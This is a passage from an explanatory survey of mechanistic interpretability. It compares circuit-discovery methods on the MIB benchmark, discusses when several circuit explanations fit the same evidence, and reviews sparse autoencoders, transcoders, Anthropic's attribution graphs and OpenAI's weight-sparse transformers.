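*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that combines this approach with tests on ordinary models. Its tasks are IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions from the ARC data set. The ordinary models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. The researchers also trained an InterpBench-style model to perform IOI with a known circuit.

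For the known circuit, the benchmark reports the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen true edge above a randomly chosen other edge. Guessing would give 0.5. Ordinary models have no answer key, so there the benchmark measures faithfulness f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and calculates

circuit–model distance = area between the curve of f and the line f = 1

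A distance of 0 is best. The table shows some of the original results.

| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | IOI, GPT-2 small (lower is better) | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B (lower is better) | Harder ARC questions, Llama-3.1 8B (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Patching every edge separately | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
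| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.76 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG with blended inputs performs best on average across the ordinary models. A competition described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) has since used the benchmark, and the leaderboard still accepts entries, so these figures are a starting point and may not include the best current methods.

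The distance measure depends little on how well small circuits perform. Half of the area comes from circuits with between 50% and 100% of the edges, and only a twentieth comes from circuits with less than 5%. If a method's circuits recovered nothing with up to 2% of the edges and everything with 5% or more, its distance would still be about 0.03, the same as EAP-IG's on GPT-2 small. If they recovered nothing until they contained the whole model, the distance would be 0.75, about the same as random scores achieved.

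The two kinds of test also rank methods differently. Patching every edge separately gave the best result on IOI in GPT-2 small, but it ranked the edges of the known circuit worse than guessing, scoring 0.28 where guessing would score 0.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few prompts, because the method is slow, and that effects measured one edge at a time may not predict the effect of removing many. Using too few prompts would normally push the score towards 0.5, so that alone is unlikely to explain the result. Information flow routes, which looks for similar vectors without intervening on the model, ranked the known edges as well as one version of EAP-IG but found much less faithful circuits in most of the ordinary models.

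A second part of the benchmark uses interchange interventions to test whether methods can locate a named variable. With distributed alignment search on Llama-3.1 8B, swaps at each variable's best layer produced the predicted answer 93% of the time for the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, but only 66% of the time for the carried digit in two-digit addition. The method may have missed the carried digit, or Llama may not carry digits in the way the proposed algorithm does. The benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations because nobody knows how Llama adds.

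Success on known circuits is only partial evidence of success on ordinary models. A compiled model contains little besides the program it was built from, while GPT-2 small has backup heads and components that serve many tasks at once. The Tracr results in Shi and colleagues' strict tests confirm that a correct circuit can pass, but they don't show whether one would pass in a model with backups. There, a correct but incomplete list of heads might fail the independence test because the backups take over. Failure on a known circuit is more useful evidence, because the researcher can compare the result with the known circuit and see which edges the method got wrong.

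## Whether several circuits can fit the same evidence

When nobody knows a model's circuit in advance, two different explanations may both pass every test. In that case, the researcher cannot tell which is right.

An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that passes the tests applied to it. The term comes from statistics, where a parameter is identifiable if the data can determine a single value for it. Identifiability depends on the tests as well as the model, since a stricter test may rule out all but one of the explanations that passed a looser test.

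Two explanations that pass the tests can involve different subgraphs, as when one traces a behaviour through layer 4 and the other through layer 6. They can also assign different algorithms to the same subgraph, like the digit-adding and parity-checking accounts of the odd-or-even model. Or they can describe the same algorithm in different ways. Suppose a neuron is active when two inputs are both true. One researcher labels its active state "both", another labels its inactive state "not both", and each describes the next step accordingly. Their formulas look different but predict the same result for every intervention.

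### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues looked for rival explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

They searched in two ways. In the first, they ran every possible subgraph as a separate network and kept those with perfect accuracy. For each neuron in these circuits, they listed every logic gate that fitted its activations, given the labels already assigned to the neurons feeding it. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 consistent labellings each, or more than 45,000 explanations in total. In the second search, they started with two formulas for XOR and looked for neurons where interchange interventions always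 gave the output the formula predicted. They found such neurons for both formulas, with 159 possible matches in total.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that started with formulas. These medians exclude networks where a search found nothing. No network had exactly one labelled circuit. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates, perhaps because they had less spare capacity.

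Preferring the sparsest circuit as a tie-breaker did not leave a single explanation in another XOR network, where Méloux and colleagues found 59 perfect circuits. One of the 12 sparsest still had 24 possible labellings, so choosing that circuit would not have shown which algorithm it runs. The researchers are also right to question why an entirely different explanation should be rejected for needing one more node, because training does not necessarily produce the smallest mechanism that would work.

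The totals overstate the disagreement. The 85 circuits presumably include the complete network, which trivially matches itself. Some of the rival algorithms are also equivalent. In the network with 59 circuits, four formulas passed the interchange test. One amounts to "at least one input is true, and not both", and another to "it is false that both or neither are true". These two are logically equivalent, and they fit the same neurons with the labels inverted. The other two formulas form a similar pair, which computes XOR and then redundantly checks that at least one input is true. The four formulas therefore describe only two algorithms, which differ only by that redundant check.

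The ambiguity about location is harder to dismiss. Two neurons in the first hidden layer each qualified as the place where the network computes whether at least one input is true.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They searched only its final layers, which were about as small as the XOR networks, and found 3,209 valid circuits. Realistic inputs therefore did not remove the ambiguity, but searching such a small part gives only weak evidence about large networks.

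### The dispute over permutations

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks with one hidden layer to take two permutations, or rearrangements, of five items and output the single permutation that results from applying one after the other. Five items have 120 permutations, so there are only 14,400 possible pairs, and researchers can test all of them.

Mathematicians can assign each permutation g a matrix ρ(g), so that multiplying the matrices for a and b gives the matrix for their combination, ab. Such an assignment is called a representation. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network works as follows:

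1. Look up ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them in the hidden layer to get ρ(ab).
3. Score each possible answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), which is largest when c = ab.

The evidence for this was substantial. In the main network, the embeddings used 17 of 120 possible dimensions, exactly the number needed for two representations. The traces for these two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Ablating the hidden-layer directions that carry ρ(ab) for the larger representation raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing. Ablating the directions for ρ(a) and ρ(b) made no difference.

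Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same architecture and task in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* but reached a different conclusion. They noticed that each permutation's contribution to a neuron takes only a few distinct values. For example, the value may depend only on where the permutation sends item 1. The permutations that share a value form a coset, which is one of the equal-sized blocks into which a subgroup divides a group.

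For example, suppose the first permutation contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 to a neuron's input, depending on where it sends item 1. The second contributes the negative of one of these numbers, depending on which place it moves to place 5. The two contributions cancel exactly when the combined permutation sends item 1 to place 5, so if the neuron fires, the combined permutation must send item 1 somewhere else. There are 25 pairs of items and places, and knowing for every pair whether the combined permutation sends that item to that place is enough to identify the permutation.

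Stander and colleagues found some concentration on cosets in over 99% of the neurons they examined. Removing the neurons without it left accuracy unchanged in 126 of 128 networks, but this is a weak test because it removed only about one of each network's 128 neurons on average. In more interesting interventions, reversing the sign of one permutation's contribution reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing both left it at 100%. Replacing the ReLU function, which turns negative values into zero, with the absolute value also left accuracy at 100% and lowered the loss. They had expected this because, on their account, a neuron only needs to distinguish zero from everything else.

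They also argued that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fits cosets equally well. For instance, a network that counts how many cosets ab and c share would produce logits that correlate with the traces.

### How the two accounts fit together

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both earlier teams had described individual neurons correctly. Each permutation's contribution to a neuron is a combination of entries from one representation's matrices, as Chughtai and colleagues had found, and it is also constant on cosets. Wu and colleagues proved that any function with both properties has a specific form, which involves a finite set of vectors that the matrices rearrange among themselves. For the main representation, these are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

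Neither earlier account had explained how the neurons work together. Wu and colleagues found at least one neuron for each ordered pair of vectors b and b′, which makes 25 pairs. Together, these neurons score a candidate answer z for the inputs x and y:

score(z) = −Σ_{b,b′} [bᵀ ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹) b′] · ReLU[aᵀ(b − b′)]

Here, a is a fixed direction, not one of the input permutations. If z is the right answer, x⁻¹zy⁻¹ is the identity permutation, so the first bracket is bᵀb′. This product is large and positive when b and b′ are the same vector, but the ReLU term is then zero. When the vectors differ, the product is negative, and the minus sign in front makes the contribution positive. If z is a wrong answer, some pairs with a large product have a nonzero ReLU term, which lowers the score. This explains the multiplication step that Chughtai and colleagues had left as a black box.

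It also explains a puzzling result from their study, in which networks learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another. The smallest suitable set of vectors has 5 members for the common representation, which therefore needs at least 25 neurons, and 10 for the rare one, which needs at least 100.

Wu and colleagues then used their explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for a network. Their program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. It calculates how far the right answer outscores the others in that network, and the most that the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. Whenever the margin is larger than the possible difference, the real network must also be right. The real network's accuracy is therefore at least the percentage of inputs that meet this condition.

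Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, in about a third of the time needed to check every input. A similar program based on cosets guaranteed 0% for every network. That doesn't refute the coset account, because, as they admit, their program may have made unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions. But their own explanation also guaranteed 0% for about half of the networks. Many of these worked differently, for example by lacking neurons for some of the pairs, so they claim to understand only about half of the networks.

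A high guarantee is strong evidence that an explanation captures what matters for accuracy, but a different idealised network might give an equally good guarantee.

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) use this dispute in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* to argue for continuous public review of interpretability research. They describe the first two accounts as partly correct but impossible to compare because of their methods. The case for more review is reasonable, but the accounts were comparable because they concerned the same task and architecture, and their main observations about neurons were compatible. The accounts conflicted because both groups inferred a complete algorithm from properties that determined only part of it.

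### Whether harder tests narrow the field

One reply to non-uniqueness is that researchers should use stronger interventions. This works when the rival explanations predict different results. In the XOR circuit with 24 labellings, one set of labels gives two neurons in the second hidden layer, here called P and Q, the following values:

| Inputs | P | Q | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both false | 1 | 1 | 0 |
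| Exactly one true | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both true | 1 | 0 | 0 |

One explanation is that the output is "not P", and another is that it is "Q and not P". Both fit every row, because they disagree only when P and Q are both 0, which never happens in a normal run. An interchange intervention can create that case by running the network with exactly one true input and copying in Q's value from a run with both inputs true. The first explanation predicts an answer of 1 and the second predicts 0, so a single swap would eliminate at least one of them.

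Many of the labellings that Méloux and colleagues counted might fail tests like this. But they also started from formulas and found several explanations that passed interchange tests. Those tests swapped one variable at a time, so swapping several together might rule out more explanations. Flexible alignments, however, can make almost any algorithm pass such tests.

The permutation dispute shows that an intervention can seem more decisive than it is. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset account could not fit, and got results in the same direction. The original results were therefore only weak support for cosets. Before running an intervention, researchers should work out what each rival explanation predicts, because even a dramatic effect cannot help to choose between explanations that all predict it.

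Even a full set of counterfactual tests may not single out one circuit. In an XOR network with two neurons in each hidden layer, several circuits scored perfectly when restored in a corrupted run or ablated in a normal one. Ablating and restoring everything outside the circuit favoured one set of neurons, but several ways of connecting those neurons still scored equally well.

### Different edges, same mechanism

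Another reply is that circuits with different edges may not be rival explanations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested this with a copying task, in which the model has to produce D after a prompt such as "A B C D … A B C". The task stayed the same across five conditions, but the tokens came from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common in the training data, or from a mixed control. ACDC extracted three circuits per condition in each of five Pythia models, 75 in total.

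Circuits from different token-frequency bands had different edges, and the circuits for rare tokens were larger. These differences alone don't show that the models copy rare and common tokens in different ways. Edges found in only one band also helped on the others, and in every model above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most bands were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Internal activations were also interchangeable between bands. Repeated searches within one band found different edges, so much of the variation came from the search.

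Tests that find no difference are convincing only if they could have found one. The study therefore included small transformers trained to either copy a token from the prompt or answer from memorised pairs, depending on a cue. Ablations first confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the same series of tests then detected the difference.

This is good evidence that circuits with different edges can use the same mechanism. But the tests could reliably detect only accuracy differences of at least about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. They also did not cover differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

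A test that keeps too much of the model may also make a circuit look better than it is. In the same study, keeping every outgoing connection from a circuit's components, instead of only the selected edges, raised accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points. In that case, the selected edges alone achieved at most 15%. A circuit whose edges perform this poorly alone is an incomplete explanation, and if it differs from another circuit, the difference is not evidence of a second mechanism.

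The practical test is to run each circuit on the other's prompts. The copying circuits passed this test, but some of the entity-binding circuits described earlier did not.

### When non-uniqueness matters

Some researchers take the pragmatic view that if an explanation makes the right predictions and lets people control the model, it may not matter that other explanations do too. Méloux and colleagues discuss this view sympathetically. For example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe motion differently but predict the same experimental results.

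This reply is good when two explanations agree for everything the user wants to do with them, but less convincing when they agree only on the inputs tested so far. In a two-neuron-wide XOR network trained without noise, either of two circuits was adequate for the four ordinary inputs. One stayed closer to the full network when the inputs were slightly noisy, and the other did when they were much larger than usual.

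Control is also a stricter requirement than prediction. In the earlier model with two routes to an answer, knowing one route may be enough to strengthen the behaviour, but not to stop it.

Even the only correct explanation of one network may be wrong about another. This problem is separate from having several explanations for one network. Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks that differed only in their random starting values, and the networks learned different representations.

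The possibility that several circuits fit the same evidence matters most when someone wants to show that a model does *not* use something. Suppose two explanations of a bank's loan-approval model fit all the tests. In one, the model uses only income. In the other, it also uses the applicant's postcode, which closely matched income in the test cases. An auditor who has found only the first explanation might report that the model ignores postcodes, but the evidence doesn't support that. The auditor needs to test cases where the postcode changes and income stays the same, and also check that the model can't infer where the applicant lives in some other way.

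## Circuits built from learned features and sparse weights

Most circuits described so far consist of attention heads, MLP layers or neurons. These units come from the model's architecture, and training doesn't force each one to do only one job. Some researchers therefore train a second network to split a model's activations into features, and build circuits from those. Others train the language model with so few connections that its own neurons become easier to interpret.

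### Several jobs in one unit

A unit is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that models represent more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons.

Suppose a layer has two neurons but needs to represent three features. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

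If only A is active, the dot product of the activation with A's direction is 1. The dot product with B's or C's direction is −0.5, which a ReLU turns into zero. The three features can therefore share two neurons as long as they are rarely active together. If A and B are both active, the dot product with each of their directions is only 0.5.

Ablating the first neuron disturbs all three features. If performance drops, the researcher knows that the neuron matters but not which feature the task depends on. The neuron also has no single function that a claim about its role could describe. Larger units have the same problem, including the MLP layers that Li and Subramani found in the circuits for many different tasks.

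### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild an activation x from a few active features:

f = ReLU(W_enc · x + b), x̂ = W_dec · f

Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ f_i. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most features at zero. Column i of W_dec is the direction of feature i, and f_i is how active that feature is. There are many more features than dimensions. For example, *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used 24,576 features for each 768-dimensional activation of GPT-2 small. Researchers usually label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most, so the labels have the weaknesses of top-activating examples described earlier.

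A transcoder has the same design as an SAE, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input instead of reconstructing an activation. This makes circuits easier to trace, because the effect of an earlier feature on a transcoder feature depends on a fixed weight and doesn't pass through thousands of polysemantic neurons.

Neither kind of network makes a perfect copy. The difference x − x̂ (for a transcoder, the layer's real output minus the predicted one) is the reconstruction error. Ge and colleagues' transcoders explained between 73% and 94% of the variance in the MLP layers' outputs. When the researchers replaced a single layer with its transcoder, the model kept between 77% and 99.7% of the benefit the layer brings to next-token prediction. A researcher can leave out the reconstruction error, which changes the model, or keep it as part of the circuit that nobody can interpret.

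### Sparse feature circuits

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) studied subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, open models with about 70 million and 2 billion parameters. After "The girls that the teacher sees", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". They split the activations at each layer into SAE features and an error, which is the part the SAE fails to reconstruct, and treated each feature and each error as a node. Because the nodes add up to the original activation, the model behaves normally until a node is ablated.

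A node's score is the change in the metric when the node's value is replaced with its value on a matching prompt, here one that starts with "The girl". Gemma has too many features to test one by one, so Marks and colleagues estimated the scores from averaged gradients, much as EAP-IG does. They kept nodes whose score exceeded a threshold in absolute value, and chose edges in a similar way.

To test the circuits, they mean-ablated every node outside them and measured faithfulness on new prompts. Faithfulness is 0 when every node is ablated and 1 for the full model. About 100 nodes accounted for most of Pythia's performance, and about 500 for most of Gemma's. Circuits of neurons needed about 1,500 nodes in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma to account for half. Ablating just a few of the feature circuit's nodes eliminated the models' ability to do the task, while the same damage required ablating hundreds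 of neurons in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

The comparison makes the features look somewhat better than they are, because the circuits also include error nodes. Each error node is a whole vector containing everything the SAE missed, while a feature is one number. Without the residual stream's error nodes, the circuits performed much worse, however many features they included. Marks and colleagues also left the first third of each circuit out of the evaluation, because early features respond to particular words and the test prompts used different ones. The steps that detect grammatical number from the words are therefore mostly untested.

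The researchers also interpreted circuits that are less faithful than these results suggest. They chose circuits small enough to label by hand, with 86 nodes for Pythia and 223 for Gemma. Each had a faithfulness of only 0.21, so it covers about a fifth of the behaviour. They give a sensible account of these circuits, in which some features in both models detect whether the main subject is plural and promote the matching verb, while others carry that information past the end of the relative clause.

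Using the labels to modify a model gives better evidence that they are accurate. Marks and colleagues started with a profession classifier trained on data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. They ablated the features that a person judged irrelevant to profession, and the classifier performed better on data without that pattern. The ablation probably would not have helped if the labels had been badly wrong.

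### Hierarchical attribution

Ge and colleagues removed the need for approximate gradients by replacing GPT-2 small's MLP layers with transcoders and holding the attention patterns fixed. Each active feature then adds a fixed multiple of its activation to later features, so researchers can trace its contribution exactly.

Their search, called hierarchical attribution, works back from the output and scores each feature as its activation times the output's gradient with respect to it. Other methods calculate all the scores before dropping the low ones. Hierarchical attribution drops a feature as soon as its score falls below the threshold, and gives earlier features no credit for acting through it. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and an early feature contributes 0.4 to the output through each of three later features, which have no other inputs. Both methods drop the three later features, but the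 usual method still gives the early feature a score of 1.2 and keeps it, although it no longer has a route to the output. Hierarchical attribution gives it a score of 0 and drops it. "Hierarchical" refers to distance from the output, since the features are the same size throughout.

On 20 IOI prompts, this method consistently recovered more of the answer's logit than the usual one for the same number of nodes. Ge and colleagues calculated the recovered logit by adding up contributions within the graph, without ablating anything, which they point out avoids self-repair. However, the result therefore describes a linear graph with all reconstruction errors removed, and doesn't show what GPT-2 small does when the other features are gone. The algorithm also keeps only features with a positive score above the threshold, so it discards any that lower the answer's logit, as the Negative Name Movers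 do.

The features revealed a difference that the head-level circuit had missed. Ge and colleagues compared two prompts that differ only in whether Mary or John comes first. The same heads moved the name "Mary" to the end in both prompts, but they relied on different features. When Mary came second, the Name Movers found the name using a feature that marks it as following "and". They used a feature that marks a likely main topic when Mary came first. This may help explain why Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit's score depends on the order of the names. But the interpretation rests on two examples, and Ge and colleagues themselves call it non-rigorous. They also describe their results as strongly consistent with the known circuit, though only seven of the ten heads they list are among Wang and colleagues' 26.

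### How Anthropic builds an attribution graph

In March 2025, the AI company Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues), which describes a seven-step method for tracing features through much larger models. The method explains how a single prompt leads to a single next token.

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the reconstructed MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.
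2. Put the transcoder in place of the MLP layers to get a replacement model.
3. Correct the replacement model for one prompt. At each layer and position, add an error node that supplies whatever the reconstruction lacks, and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their original values. This gives a local replacement model.
4. Draw a graph that connects the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the likely outputs. The strength of an edge is the source's activation times the weight between the two nodes.
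5. Prune the graph, keeping the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output over all paths.
6. Group features by hand into supernodes. Three features that respond to "digital" in different contexts can become one supernode if only the word's first letter matters for this prompt.
7. Change a supernode's features in the original model, and check whether later supernodes and the output respond as the graph predicts.

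Before the correction in step 3, the best replacement for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test covered only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so it left out the easiest ones.

After the correction, the outputs match exactly only because the error nodes supply whatever the features miss. Suppose an MLP layer writes 10 in some direction and the transcoder's features account for 8 of it. The error node supplies the other 2, and it would bring the total to 10 whatever the features were. If a researcher then removes a feature that contributes 3, the local replacement model gives 7, but the real layer might give 5 or 9. Only the last step, an experiment on the original model, can show what the real layer does.

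Pruning typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by about 20%. For one prompt about an acronym, the default setting kept 55 nodes and scored 0.70 for completeness, while a looser setting kept 236 nodes and scored 0.87. The completeness score measures how much of the important nodes' input comes from nodes in the graph rather than from errors or pruned nodes. The diagrams shown to readers are even simpler. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure whether these diagrams are sufficient, because the diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting features such as "this is a maths problem".

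### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

One published graph explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95. It contains two main kinds of path. In the paths for the last digits, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a lookup feature for that combination, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. In the paths for rough size, features for numbers near 30 and near 59 activate a feature for sums near 92. Together, the paths activate features for sums ending in 95.

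There is a mathematical reason to expect something like the lookup features. A feature's input is a sum of contributions from the two numbers. If a feature is active for 1+4 and for 2+3, it must also be active for 1+3 or 2+4, because the second two pairs together contain the same numbers in the same positions as the first two, and so provide the same total input. No feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers, so the model needs an intermediate step.

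To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of each supernode's activations in the original model.

| Features reversed | Effect |
|---|---|
| First number ends in 6 | The last-digit path weakens, the size path mostly survives, and the answer becomes 98 |
| Second number ends in 9 | The last-digit path weakens and the answer becomes 91 |
| Numbers near 30 or near 59 | The size path weakens and the last-digit path survives |
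| Lookup of 6 and 9 | The answers spread over a range of about 5 |
| Sum ends in 95 | The answers spread over a wider range |

These results are good evidence for separate paths, since disrupting the last digit left the 9 in the tens place. They do not explain the wrong answers. Adding 9 to itself would account for the 98, but by the same reasoning, reversing "ends in 9" should have given 92, and it gave 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such numbers.

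The interventions are also blunt. A feature's activation is never negative in a normal run, so reversing its sign gives later layers an input they would not otherwise receive. The researchers kept the attention patterns fixed and usually reported the range of layers where the intervention had the largest effect. The results are therefore better evidence for the direction of the effects than for their size.

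Addition was unusually easy to study because the researchers could plot each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. When they had only examples from ordinary text, they mislabelled many features. For instance, they took a lookup feature for 6 and 9 to be a feature for any sum ending in 5. Researchers rarely have a complete set of inputs for features related to refusal or deception, so similar mistakes there would be much harder to notice.

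### What the graphs leave out

The method's largest gap is in explaining attention. It freezes the attention patterns, so a graph can trace what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku connects the earlier "Sally" to the output "Sally" but omits how the model found the word that had followed "Aunt". Researchers had already explained this step in simpler models with induction heads, and Ameisen and colleagues accept that their method could be considered a step backwards here. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph also failed to explain how the model identified 1945 as the correct answer.

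Later in 2025, Kamath and colleagues extended the method by scoring how features at the query and key positions combine to direct attention. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) call this progress but note that the computation is usually spread over too many heads for a simple circuit to emerge.

Reconstruction errors can hide the mechanism too. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a malware request written in scrambled capitals, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they couldn't trace what had caused the refusal. The graphs also omit inactive features, which can matter a great deal. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that it suppresses when it recognises a name, so explaining why it answers a question requires explaining why those features are off.

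Features can also be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, and larger transcoders tended to produce even narrower features. Circuits traced on different prompts may therefore contain different features, even if the mechanism is the same.

All this limits how often the method works. According to Knowledge Atlas, a collection of third-party notes on Anthropic's papers, the method gave a satisfying insight for only about 25% of prompts. That figure is second-hand, and "satisfying" is a matter of judgement. If the figure is roughly right, the published case studies come from the minority of prompts where the method succeeded, so they shouldn't be taken as typical.

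Outsiders can now try the method with *circuit-tracer*, a free implementation that Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released for open models of up to 14 billion parameters. Neuronpedia, an online interpretability platform, has published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind.

### Training a model to have small circuits

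Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to avoid needing a substitute. They trained small transformers on Python code, and after each training step they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron in such a model has only a few connections, which makes it hard to spread one feature over many neurons.

They then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they trained a mask to find the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. Each node in a circuit is a single neuron, a single channel of an attention head, or a single read from or write to the residual stream.

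The mask replaces each deleted node with its average value over all the training text, which is a stricter test than averaging over the task's own prompts. Gao and colleagues considered swapping in values from matched prompts, but found that this made good scores too easy to get. In one task, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so swapping values would miss the part of the circuit that copies the name.

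The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than circuits in dense models (ordinary models with few zero weights) that predicted text equally well. Ablating a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact badly damaged performance on its task. However, the researchers fitted a scale and a shift to the output logits after pruning, which favours the circuits. They say it is unclear whether this adjustment is justified in general.

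The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string. The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, so even for a circuit this small, the explanation leaves out most of their connections.

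A circuit for nested lists led to better evidence, because it predicted mistakes that nobody had looked for and that a faithfulness score on the original prompts would not have revealed. To decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and compares the result with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with 2 open brackets in 10 tokens has an average of 0.2, so the model closes it correctly. With 2 open brackets in 40 tokens, the average is 0.05, and the model should mistake the list for a flat one. Gao and colleagues found that the full, unpruned model does fail on long nested lists. They could also make it close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched open brackets in a comment beforehand.

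Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, each of which took about a day. They chose circuits that looked simple, so these were favourable cases. They describe the one that tracks a variable's type as only partially interpretable.

They also admit that their circuits are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing. Values of a node that were supposed to mean the same thing were interchangeable on only some tasks. In early experiments, replacing the values of irrelevant nodes with values from random training text was a much harder test to pass than mean ablation.

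Gao and colleagues argue that mean ablation is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is, because unnatural values should usually hurt performance. Geng and colleagues' experiments give some reason to doubt this, since mean ablation often misranked the published IOI circuit and its altered versions. The successful predictions about lists are more convincing than the ablation scores because they are about the behavior of the whole model, with nothing ablated.

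### Getting back to the original model

An attribution graph describes a local replacement model, so applying its explanation to the original model requires further evidence. Ameisen and colleagues provide some of this evidence. They compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made the same changes to both models and compared the results. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions), but the normalised squared error was about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over further layers.

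The graphs are therefore more reliable for short steps than for long chains, and each important step needs its own intervention. Some differences come from the transcoder's design. For a prompt about Copenhagen, a version with a separate transcoder for each layer showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other across several layers. The cross-layer version merged these steps into features in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read, but it omits the reinforcing loop if the original model has one.

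Circuits in weight-sparse models do not have this problem, because they are made of the model's own neurons and weights. But nobody would otherwise use these models, because they take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable systems. The circuits are useful for understanding ordinary models only if ordinary models work in a similar way.

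There is some evidence that sparse and dense models use similar mechanisms. They find the same tokens hard to predict, about as consistently as two dense models trained from different starting values. Like sparse models, similarly capable dense models fail on long nested lists. But models with different mechanisms can make the same mistakes, and many ways of counting brackets would become less accurate as lists get longer.

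Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models together with "bridges", which translate activations between the sparse model and an existing dense one. In a four-layer sparse model, they changed the signal for a double quotation mark to that for a single one, then used a bridge to apply the corresponding change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

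This shows that the translated signal can control the dense model's choice, but not that the dense model normally makes the choice with a similar circuit. The change could work through a dormant route, as in the illusions that Makelov and colleagues described. A more direct test would be to remove the translated signal from the dense model and see whether the model still closes strings correctly.

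## Combining independent evidence into a standard of proof

A wrong explanation can pass any one of the tests described so far. For example, an ablation can favour the wrong circuit, and a flexible alignment can do the task itself. Passing several tests is much better evidence if the tests go wrong for different reasons. "Zoom In", by Olah and colleagues, is an early example that gives seven arguments that certain neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, detect curves.

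### Seven arguments for curve detectors

The neurons are in an early layer and respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each one responds most strongly to curves at a particular angle, and together they cover all angles.

| Argument | Finding | Mistake it makes unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | Adjusting an image to make the neuron fire as strongly as possible produces curves | The neuron responds to something that merely accompanies curves in photographs |
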